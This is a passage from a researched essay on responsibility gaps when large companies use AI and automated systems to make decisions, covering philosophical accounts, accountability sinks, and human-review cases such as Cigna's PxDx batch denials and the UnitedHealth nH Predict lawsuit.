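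Even a perfect survey could not settle whether the general deserves blame. Many of the study's participants also held software morally responsible, which nearly all philosophers consider a mistake, so their intuitions are weak evidence for either side. The study is better evidence of a practical danger. If people are willing to blame software, a careless company may be blamed less than it deserves, and an innocent employee could become a scapegoat for a careful company.

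### Missing control and missing knowledge

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose looking for missing control instead of missing blame. They say an agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that cannot do this should at least behave as though it could. It has a control gap if its control falls short of that standard and this exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A hiring system that would reject people because of their race has a control gap even before it has done so.

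The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call them "enablers", while "operators" contribute directly to each decision. In their example, a worker gets hurt at an industrial plant because the safety officers and managers never put the right protections in place. The operators have an excuse, since safety was somebody else's job, but the enablers are indirectly to blame. The managers who buy and configure a hiring system are in a similar position to these enablers.

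A company could close a control gap by giving employees enough understanding and power to correct the system, or by adding technical barriers, such as software that holds back rejection emails if one group's selection rate falls below a set level. Regulators could demand certification or forbid certain uses. In theory, engineers could also build a machine that responds to moral reasons by itself, but a company cannot count on that for its hiring.

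The amount of control needed depends on how much risk is acceptable. Critics have complained that, on this account, a machine would be acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that the standard for machines may be higher, because people may forgive human weaknesses that they would not accept in a product. A system that halved the number of wrongful rejections could therefore still have a control gap.

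The account is most useful before any harm happens, when a company can use it to look for missing control. It works less well for a dangerous fault that nobody could have found. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap is due to a failure by the enablers, who are in principle to blame. But they also accept excuses, and the developers in Schmidt's case seem to have one. If that excuse is good, there was too little control over the system and nobody is to blame for that either. The responsibility gap then remains, although the company now knows what it has to fix.

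Sometimes someone is to blame, but it is hard to tell who. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, splits the old concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where there is a fault in how control is distributed. The tester who deleted a bad result to meet a deadline would create an epistemic gap, because someone is to blame and an investigator with the right records could find out who. Better record-keeping makes that person easier to identify, but it does not give anyone more control over the system.

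Both problems often start with how a company delegates decisions. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that gaps come from the way organisations structure delegation, not from complexity. This explanation fits a company that assigned nobody to test the finished system. It fits Schmidt's case less well, because the company there had arranged for testing and still missed the fault.

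### Too many people to answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks the problem is an abundance of responsible people. He understands responsibility as answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. A person is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

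Kiener builds on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but he would be terribly disrespectful to the parents if he shrugged off the death as nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he had taken care, even if they already know it. Kiener concludes that an obligation to guard against harm still has force when it is too late to prevent the harm. It then requires the next best thing, which includes giving an answer.

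Learning systems usually have many contributors. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car skids and crashes. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault, but both are answerable. The same goes for a hiring system's data team, product manager and auditor, and for the managers who chose to use it. Adding people does not reduce anyone's duty to answer, although a smaller contribution may make that duty less pressing.

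Getting an answer from everyone involved is not feasible, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unfair. If 40 people contributed to a system that wrongly rejected 50 applicants, and each had to answer to every applicant, they would have to give 2,000 answers. Kiener suggests that a suitable person could volunteer to take responsibility, which would avoid unfairly singling someone out. A company could ask for a volunteer before it starts using the system and give that person access to the records, since otherwise a rejected applicant may get an apology from someone who knows nothing about her case.

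Kiener's account explains why "the system did it" is such a poor reply to a rejected applicant, even if every employee was careful. But she may get 40 sincere explanations and still feel that nobody has taken the blame. Kiener anticipates this objection and replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. He challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say what blame would add.

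They have at least a partial answer. Blame condemns what someone did, while an explanation may only describe bad luck, and the applicant has a reason to want condemnation if someone wronged her. But if nobody did anything to condemn, blaming an employee just to satisfy her would be unfair. So Kiener fills the gap in accountability and shows that much of what victims want does not depend on fault, but he does not try to show that anyone is culpable for the careful company's mistake.

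### Gaps worth having

A few philosophers think that some responsibility gaps are desirable. Danaher writes about tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients. People deal with such choices by denying the conflict, delegating the choice to someone else or accepting responsibility themselves. Each response has drawbacks. For instance, Facebook's content moderators, who look at disturbing posts so that its users don't have to, are under heavy psychological strain. A machine would not suffer like this, but Danaher thinks people get the full benefit of delegating to one only if they accept that nobody will be responsible for the outcome.

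One objection is that somebody still chose to delegate. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci gives a case similar to hospital managers letting a machine divide the budget between treatments. He argues that the managers remain as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher compares delegation to two farmers asking an arbitrator to split a disputed field, a decision that can be blameless whatever they think of the result. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice, so nothing of value is lost when a machine makes that choice.

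Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) defend responsibility gaps even where there is no dilemma. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing makes a person's life go worse, even if nobody ever finds out. If your daughter and a stranger had a fight, and one of them attacked the other without cause, you would hope for your daughter's sake that she was not the attacker. In one of their cases, Smith and Jones work in the HR department of a large company and turn down Black applicants out of racism. Smith enjoys it and Jones has stopped caring. On this argument, replacing them with a machine would benefit both men, because they would no longer be wrongdoers.

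Munch and colleagues present this as a reason for automation that other reasons may outweigh, and they assume for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist. But the benefit goes to the wrong people. If the company trained the new system on Smith and Jones's decisions, it would probably go on rejecting Black applicants. Smith and Jones would be better off in one respect, but the applicants would gain nothing and lose someone to blame. A company that knew about the racism should investigate those decisions before it automates anything.

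Most company decisions are not tragic either. An insurer may face a real dilemma if it can afford to pay only one of two equally deserving claims, but if a claim is valid and the insurer has the money, it should pay. Danaher accepts that companies might misuse his argument, and discusses "agency laundering", which means obscuring one's responsibility by handing a decision to something else. His example is Facebook, which earned money from antisemitic adverts but denied responsibility for them on the grounds that its recommendation system was complex. He wants companies to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. He also suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

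Who pays into such a fund affects a company's incentive to find errors. Suppose an insurer saves £300,000 a year in wages by automating its claims, and the system refuses valid claims worth £500,000. If nobody corrects the errors, the insurer is £800,000 better off. A fund paid for by taxpayers would compensate the customers but let the insurer keep the £800,000, giving it little reason to look for mistakes. Charging the insurer for its own errors would reduce its gain to the £300,000 it saved in wages.

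A company that automates to escape blame does not create a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people who set up a machine to do harm so that nobody can blame them are indirectly to blame for what it does, because they planned it. Munch and colleagues set aside the question of whether anyone can create a gap on purpose. A company might instead automate to save wages and profit from a gap it never intended. It may not be culpable for this, but it has a good reason to compensate the people harmed. The argument that some gaps are valuable therefore gives little support to companies that profit from them.

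### Careless and careful deployment

A company is careless if it uses a system without the checks its risks require, or keeps using it unchanged after learning of a serious problem. The company may have had no control over a particular decision, such as a rejection, but its managers could have tested the system, limited it or chosen not to use it. Not knowing which manager was at fault does not mean that nobody was responsible.

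Care is harder to define, because no company can test everything. In the earlier example, the system shortlisted two of 20 Black women, compared with 30% of everyone else. Even if it treated Black women the same as other applicants, a result at least that bad would occur about 3.5% of the time. A company that checked 100 groups of 20 people could expect three or four such results by chance, so it could not treat each one as proof of discrimination.

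The company could, however, run the system on old applications from Black women without sending anyone a decision. With 200 applications, it could clearly distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 30%. A company that has these files and sees the first warning has little excuse for skipping the second test. Its excuse is much stronger if there are too few applications to learn from and the harm is limited.

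A gap in blame could remain only if the company deployed the system carefully, meaning that it had good reason to use the system and no test it could reasonably have run would have revealed the fault. The harm must also wrong someone, since bad luck alone does not call for blame. Schmidt's recruitment case nearly meets these conditions. The applicant has been wronged, and people at the company owe her an explanation and an attempt to put things right, but it is hard to find an individual who deserves blame in proportion to the discrimination. Blaming the company itself might close the gap, if a company can deserve blame separately from its members.

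A careful company's excuse lasts only until a complaint or a new count of rejections by group reveals the fault. After that, managers who leave the system unchanged can be to blame, in the ordinary way, for the next rejection.

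## Why large companies are thought to need clear answers most

Many faults in company decisions never come to light. This is one reason to think large companies need clear answers about responsibility more urgently than the armies, carmakers and hospitals that philosophers usually discuss. This ranking is not a consensus, because although several authors say the problem is serious in companies, few compare companies with anything else.

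### Who comes close to making the claim

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis comes closest to arguing that large companies need clear answers most. He predicted on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that algorithms would replace employees as "the leading cause of corporate harm". In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he adds that corporations design and run the algorithms with "the most significant social impacts".

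The prediction compares algorithms with employees and leaves out armies and hospitals. The claim about social impact does rank companies above other users of AI, but "companies" there includes makers of robots and cars. Diamantis opens with the deaths of Wanda Holbrook, crushed by a robot at a car plant in 2015, and Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in 2018.

Diamantis worries mainly about incentives. Much of US law holds a company liable only if it had a certain state of mind, such as an intention to discriminate, and courts look for that state of mind in its employees. If a learning system causes the harm and no employee had the required state of mind, a court may not hold the company liable. Companies would then be less exposed to lawsuits when they use software instead of employees, and Diamantis expects them to start using systems before testing them properly.

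Suppose a lender could spend $2 million on extra tests that would prevent 500 wrongful loan refusals, each worth $10,000 in damages. If it always had to pay those damages, the tests would save it $5 million. If victims won only one case in ten, the expected saving would be $500,000, and the lender would be better off skipping the tests. The same reasoning applies to any organisation that pays less for its software's mistakes than for its employees', but a company has an unusually strong motive because it keeps what it saves.

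Other authors support parts of the claim or reject it. Martin (2019), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, says that responsibility "is not clear" when algorithms help determine who gets a job, a loan or a home, which is a weaker claim than saying it is least clear there. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* instead ranks AI agents whose human owner nobody can identify as the most difficult cases. By that measure, a company's hiring system is one of the easier cases, since everyone knows which company uses it.

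### The company case beside the usual examples

Companies also build self-driving cars and diagnostic software, so the comparison makes sense only if "company decisions" means choices about people such as applicants, borrowers and customers.

| | Company decisions | Autonomous weapons | Self-driving cars | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected by one fault | Often thousands, many of them in a small way | People near the target, who may die | People in or near each car with the fault | Every patient with the condition the model misses |
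| Visibility of each harm | Low, since a wrongful rejection looks like any other | High on the spot, though an army may hide it | High, since a crash leaves wreckage | Often delayed until the illness gets worse |
| Named operator | Often nobody for the individual decision | Commander who orders the attack | Driver or monitor, but nobody in a robotaxi | Doctor who gives the diagnosis |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets and confidential data | Military secrecy | Trade secrets, but police can investigate a crash | Trade secrets, but patients can usually see their own records |
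| Who gains | Mainly the company, sometimes customers | The attacking side | Maker, passengers and perhaps other road users | Hospital and patients |
| Existing rules | Laws on discrimination, data and competition | Laws of war | Traffic and product-safety law | Negligence law and approval of medical devices |

AI errors in large companies differ from those elsewhere more in how rarely they come to light than in how many people they affect. A diagnostic model that misses a rare tumour may miss it in every hospital that uses the model, and a software fault can recur in every car of a fleet. But a missed tumour usually keeps growing, which can reveal the error, whereas if a company's system wrongly rejects a job applicant, nobody sees how well they would have done the job.

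Small losses are even harder to notice. Suppose a supermarket's pricing system adds 3% to a weekly shop of £40. Each customer loses £1.20 and probably won't notice, let alone sue, but a million customers together lose £1.2 million a week.

Some company mistakes are easy for the people affected to notice. Pazdera (2026), in *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a fraud-detection system that freezes an honest customer's account. That customer knows at once that the bank has made a mistake, whereas a rejected applicant can seldom tell whether the rejection was a mistake.

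Writers also disagree about whether many small harms are together as urgent as a few grave ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who think society must limit both the total risk from a technology and the risk to each person. If only the risk to each person mattered, a loss of £1.20 would be trivial however many people suffered it. In hiring, however, the harm to one person can be serious, because employers that use the same model may all reject the same applicant, who then loses access to a whole line of work.

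A named operator gives the victim someone to question. Nyholm, Lang and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a "deferential radiologist" who goes along with an AI system when assessing a patient's tumour. The radiologist may rely too heavily on the system, but has looked at the X-ray, and the patient knows whom to ask about the diagnosis. When a company rejects an application, often nobody there has looked at it.

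An operator can also draw blame away from a company. The car that killed Herzberg had a human monitor, who seems to have been looking down at the time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. According to an insider whom Diamantis quotes, the company "refused to take responsibility" and blamed Herzberg and the monitor. A company that rejects applicants automatically is harder to question, but it has one fewer person to blame.

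The people a company's AI system puts at risk may gain little from it, whereas a patient accepts some risk of a wrong diagnosis for the chance of a right one. Pazdera argues that firms usually take most of the efficiency gains from AI, while other people bear risks such as exclusion and constant surveillance. This claim is too strong for a hiring system that makes fewer mistakes than recruiters did, since good applicants benefit too. Weapons are the worst case in this respect, because the people near a target gain nothing from the system that endangers them.

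Lawmakers have found it easier to name a responsible party for cars than for hiring. INSEAD Knowledge's *Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms* says that blame for accidents with Tesla's semi-autonomous cars is not always clear between the driver, the car and the company. It also reports that Waymo, whose taxis have no driver to share the blame, was due to become liable for its cars' driving violations in San Francisco from July 2026. Hiring usually involves both an employer and a supplier, and the Workday case shows how long it can remain unsettled which company is responsible for a rejection.

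### Accountability sinks

Large companies tended to lose track of responsibility even before they had learning systems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that corporations and bureaucracies can create gaps in culpability without AI. Davies (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine*, goes further and calls a corporation "an artificial intelligence" because it can make decisions that none of its members intended.

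Davies calls this mechanism an accountability sink, a structure that absorbs the consequences of a decision so that nobody has to answer for it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on the book, gives the example of a hotel company where an executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest then arrives and finds no room ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but cannot hire cleaners, and the guest cannot reach the executive. Davies says that a sink has to "break a link", so that the people a decision affects cannot influence how the system works.

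An accountability sink can form without a large organisation or bad intentions. The blog 250bpm describes a couple who take weekly turns washing the dishes. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other doesn't feel responsible because it is not their week. The couple have replaced judgement with a rule, and the kitchen gets dirty without either of them choosing that.

Davies also discusses Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about Dominion's voting machines. On his account, nobody there seems to have decided to lie, and the broadcasts happened because staff understood that audience numbers came first. Facebook's skewed job adverts arose in much the same way. But Fox is a doubtful example of missing responsibility. Messages disclosed in Dominion's lawsuit showed that some hosts and executives had not believed the stories, and Fox paid $787.5 million to settle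 the case in 2023.

A hiring system that sends its rejections from an address nobody reads is a very effective accountability sink. An applicant whose file the system misread cannot reach anyone who could correct the mistake, and the managers see the lower wage bill but not the error.

According to what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Taken literally, this means that a manager who destroys the only means of reversing a decision is no longer accountable for it. The law is more plausible if it also covers what people could have changed earlier. On that reading, the hotel clerk is not accountable for the missing room, but the executive is. The managers who can change or stop a hiring system are also accountable for it, however hard they are to reach. So an accountability sink keeps victims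 from reaching the people responsible, but it does not mean that nobody is responsible.

A Working Library describes AI as an escalation of what organisations already did. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), a paper on AI agents in organisations, argues that responsibility goes missing whenever automated decisions outpace people's capacity to oversee them, even if those people are well trained and attentive. This explanation would apply equally to a heavily automated hospital or army. Companies may be more prone to the problem because oversight requires paid staff, and companies often automate to save money.

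One option in the paper is to accept the system's autonomy and treat its behaviour as a liability of the organisation. That could settle who pays, but the paper concludes that nobody would be responsible for the individual decision.

### Records without answers

Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that companies are confusing records with responsibility. Better records can make a decision auditable, meaning that someone can reconstruct how it came about and check that staff followed the procedure. But accountability requires a person who can justify the decision and accept its consequences.

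Heilbrunn gives the example of a credit officer at a large bank who receives a score based on hundreds of variables. Neither the officer nor the branch manager can fully explain the score. The data scientists understand the model's design but not every prediction, and the executives approved the system without fully understanding it. In another example, a manager marks an employee as underperforming because a dashboard recommends it. When challenged, she points to the indicators instead of giving her own judgement. Everyone can document their part, but responsibility is "invoked everywhere and assumed nowhere".

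Heilbrunn also says that accountable people become harder to find as companies get better at auditing. The paper gives no data for this, and the opposite seems at least as likely, since good records could expose a tester who had deleted a bad result. But good records do not ensure that anyone will explain a refusal to the person refused.

Heilbrunn's main philosophical idea, Günther Anders's "Promethean gap", is not specific to companies either. The gap is the difference between what people can produce and what they can understand or imagine. Anders developed the idea in response to industrial technology and nuclear weapons.

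Pazdera describes a similar drift inside companies. Managers rely on the model's output, technical teams treat ethical questions as technical ones, and directors often know too little to supervise either group. Authority moves from front-line staff to data scientists and outside suppliers, while the board remains legally responsible. Pazdera recommends explanations that people can understand, regular audits, staff with the power to suspend a system, and a say for the people the system affects.

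However, Pazdera also argues that companies could completely avoid foreseeable harms with the right protections. If so, managers who leave out those protections have a poor excuse. The argument then shows that companies often neglect their responsibility, which is a good reason to spell it out, but it gives less support to the idea that nobody is to blame.

### An owner that can pay

Companies may need philosophical clarification less than other users of AI, because the company itself is already an obvious party to hold responsible. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, a September 2025 essay on the Blog of the APA, the consultant Alexandra Frye doubts that even the most fragmented company has responsibility gaps. The company that uses a system typically controls the system's goals, limits and monitoring, and decides when staff must step in. This position is close to what Tibebu and Shemtaga call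 deflationism, the view that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty.

Frye also rejects ignorance as a defence. She distinguishes between things people know they don't know and things they cannot yet imagine. Companies already know that learning systems can be opaque and biased and can fail when conditions change, so they have a duty to test and monitor them.

This is a good argument against a careless company, but Schmidt's company knew about the danger of bias and had its system tested. Frye accepts that moral judgement should be milder when nobody could have foreseen the outcome. Responsibility then becomes a duty to repair the damage, explain what happened, compensate people and prevent a repeat, but the rejected applicant still has nobody to blame.

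Frye's legal examples are weaker than she suggests. She says courts found the company responsible in some way in each of three cases. Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation, but SafeRent, whose tenant-screening tool disadvantaged minority applicants, paid a settlement. In the lawsuits against Character.AI over suicides, she reports only that a judge rejected a free-speech defence.

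A company is also a legal person with its own money, so a victim has someone to sue. Herzberg's family reached a settlement with Uber within two weeks of her death. According to Diamantis, Holbrook's husband sued five robotics companies but could not simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to find an earlier careless act that had led indirectly to her death, and four years later none of the companies had settled.

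Both families at least knew what had happened, but a company's ability to pay does little to help a customer who never notices the extra £1.20 or an applicant who cannot tell that a rejection was wrongful.

Companies without employees would test how far ownership alone can settle who is responsible. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) warns that "algorithmic corporations" could exploit workers and manipulate prices. Davis argues that governments have the tools to prevent this, and that the main uncertainty is whether they will use them.

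### Graver harms and a wider gap

If the ranking depends on how bad each harm is, there is a stronger case for putting autonomous weapons first. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the people killed, and that it would be unethical to use weapons whose killings nobody could fairly answer for. If he is right, a responsibility gap is enough to make such a weapon wrong to use, but it is much harder to argue that a company may reject applicants only if somebody would deserve blame for every mistake. Death is also irreversible, whereas an employer that finds a mistake can offer the applicant another interview.

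Matthias himself now thinks that society already has a responsibility gap "much bigger than that generated by AI", as he said in a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*. Several of his examples are large companies, including Apple, which disputed €13 billion in tax, and the chemical producer BASF, which with other large firms has held off regulation of long-lasting "forever chemicals". By contrast, he says, he would be fined if a few drops of oil leaked from his car.

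These examples are a reason to look at companies, but they differ from the gap Matthias described in 2004. Everyone knew which company was in the tax dispute, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that Apple had to pay the €13 billion. Matthias is complaining that powerful companies escape the consequences of what they do, and stronger enforcement would help with that more than a clearer theory of responsibility.

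Matthias also rejects Danaher's suggestion that AI could take over some tragic choices. He thinks letting an AI decide is worse than rolling dice, because dice are random, while the AI's choice reflects somebody's values and only looks impartial. This matters for companies even when the choice isn't tragic. A manager who says that the system scored an applicant at 0.31 seems to be reporting a fact, although other people at the company chose what the score would measure.

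### Explanation more than blame

The claim that large companies need clear answers most fits moral accountability best, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions. A patient can question the doctor, and a crash normally brings an investigation. An applicant rejected by a company's AI system often has no operator to ask and no sign that anything went wrong, and the company may save money by leaving it that way. Kiener may be right that many people share responsibility for such a system, but even though dozens of them could owe the applicant an explanation, she may be unable to reach any of them.

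The claim is much weaker for culpability. Weapons do graver harm, and a careful hospital can have as good an excuse as a careful employer. Companies have a better case on active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, because one change to a setting can alter thousands of later decisions. But the same is largely true of hospitals that share a diagnostic model. Public accountability seldom applies to private companies.

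A company can do a lot about missing explanations without deciding who deserves blame. The person it chooses to answer complaints needs access to the records and the power to change a decision, because otherwise the applicant gets a polite reply but no remedy.

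## Can a human reviewer carry the responsibility?

An employee who answers complaints gets involved only after the harm has occurred. A company can also appoint a human reviewer who must approve a system's output, or may overturn it, before it takes effect. In her article for the Lamarr Institute, Schmidt recommends this for important decisions such as hiring. The system would advise, and a recruiter would make the decision and be responsible for the result. This would restore the direct control the company gave up, but only if the recruiter really makes the decision.

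### What a reviewer needs

To be responsible for a decision, a reviewer needs time to consider the case, information about it, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. Information and competence relate to the knowledge condition. The other three relate to the control condition, since a reviewer who may refuse but has only two seconds to decide has very little control.

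Suppose an insurer's system recommends refusing 600 claims a day, and one doctor has to approve the refusals. In an eight-hour day, the doctor has 48 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the insurer needs 13 doctors, whose salaries use up much of what the system saves.

Penalties for rejecting a recommendation can be subtle. Approving it may take one click while rejecting it takes a written justification, or a bonus may depend on the number of cases closed. Reviewers also know that a mistake looks worse if they overruled the software. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, recall that the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to one trader's unauthorised deals in 2011, after staff had failed to act on a warning from its internal systems. The chief executive resigned. Yet bank software raises so many false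 alarms about fraud that staff have to dismiss many of them, and if an employer punishes every wrong dismissal, reviewers will soon stop dismissing any alarms.

When a reviewer lacks one of the five things, responsibility usually moves to whoever arranged the work. A manager who gives one doctor 600 files a day can predict that the doctor will sign refusals without reviewing them. The doctor may share the blame for knowingly signing for reviews that never took place, even without knowing which refusals were wrong.

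### Bulk denials at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had doctors sign refusals that software had prepared. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the process from internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx, of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and doctors sign the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

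At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in that time. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

If these reports are right, the doctors had the competence to judge a claim but neither the time nor the information, since they did not open patients' files. Nothing in the reporting suggests that they lacked the authority to refuse. But Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which put some pressure on them even if nobody punished the slow doctors.

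Cigna's savings seem to have depended on the lack of review. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. It went on to add the test. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Reviewing these claims properly could therefore have cost more than paying them.

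PxDx is a fixed list, not a learning system, so people at Cigna chose every entry and could explain it. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built it, said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the list as a cheap way to block unneeded care. The managers clearly had indirect control, and the signatures made it appear that a doctor had exercised direct control as well.

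Nick van Terheyden, a patient who is also a doctor, struggled to get a real review. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The company had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

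Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that PxDx speeds up payment and cannot deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a spokesperson says the press "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their complaint alleges that about 80% of appealed refusals were overturned, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's doctors refused thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit go ahead on 31 March 2025 because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary,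 Courthouse News reports. However, three plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

No court has yet found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August, Cigna and the two remaining named plaintiffs asked for more time. They had not yet argued whether the case can proceed as a class action.

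### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, involves a more sophisticated tool, and the facts are less certain. The tool, nH Predict, comes from a UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and estimates how long they will need care in a nursing facility. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people.

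*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The patients and UnitedHealth Group disagree about almost everything a reviewer needs. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises the patients' allegations, and UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account.

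| What a reviewer needs | What the patients allege | What UnitedHealth says |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No figure | 122 doctors handle possible denials, but it gives no caseload |
| Information | Staff followed the tool whatever the patient's own doctor advised | Doctors review each patient's records and do not rely on the tool |
| Competence | The tool took the place of doctors | Licensed doctors decide, after 8 to 12 weeks' training |
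| Authority | Employees had to apply the tool's rigid criteria | Some 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses, can approve care, but only a doctor can deny it |
| No penalty | Employees who departed from the tool risked dismissal | Pay and disciplinary records are irrelevant to the case |

Even by UnitedHealth's account, care coordinators use the tool's estimates to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. If they can't tell, they pass the case to a doctor, who may end the coverage. Even a doctor who judged every file independently would not control the whole process, because the tool would still affect which files arrived and when. That influence is not necessarily wrong, since someone has to choose when to check.

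Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, adds that naviHealth's internal documents included a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projection. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day stay would have to end within five hours of the projection, leaving almost no room for judgement. Individual stays could differ much more from their projections if the target applied only to the average, as long as the differences cancelled out.

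The best-known figure in the case, a "90% error rate", comes from the patients' allegation that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. It covers only appealed denials, and by Potter's account only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials may be well below 90%, but with so few appeals, almost no errors would be found through them.

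In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients pursue the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, because UnitedHealth's policy documents had stated that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. At that stage, he had to assume that the allegations were true. In both this case and Cigna's, the surviving claims rely heavily on the insurer's promise that a person would decide, so an insurer that had promised less might have been harder to sue.

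The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its internal AI review board, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement, and how it assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. The order does not settle whether the tool decides coverage. It cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rate may have risen because software displaced doctors or because naviHealth's doctors applied the rules more strictly.

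In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filing of its premiums with regulators. The patients argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the request came far too late.

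### How much a reviewer changes

Douer and Meyer offer a way to calculate how much a reviewer contributes over many decisions:

reviewer's share = uncertainty about the outcome, given the system's part in it / uncertainty about the outcome without that knowledge

They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely.

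Suppose a system recommends refusing 20% of claims, and a reviewer overturns one in 20 of those refusals and changes nothing else. The insurer then refuses 19% of claims, so the uncertainty about whether a given claim is refused is 0.70 bits. Someone who knows the recommendations is uncertain only about the claims marked for refusal. That uncertainty is 0.29 bits for each of those claims, or 0.057 bits averaged over all claims. The reviewer's share is 0.057 / 0.70, or about 8%. Overturning a quarter of the refusals would raise it to about 27%. The share is zero for doctors who sign every refusal in a batch.

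The measure shows how much a reviewer influences decisions, not whether they are to blame. A doctor who reads every file carefully and agrees with every recommendation also scores zero. One who tosses a coin to decide whether to overturn each refusal scores highly. Douer and Meyer therefore add a separate measure of how reasonable a person's action was, given what they knew. A score near zero gives a company reason to check how its reviewers work, and a few planted errors would quickly show whether they are reading the files.

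### Article 22 and the symbolic reviewer

European law gives companies a reason to claim that a person made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally qualify.

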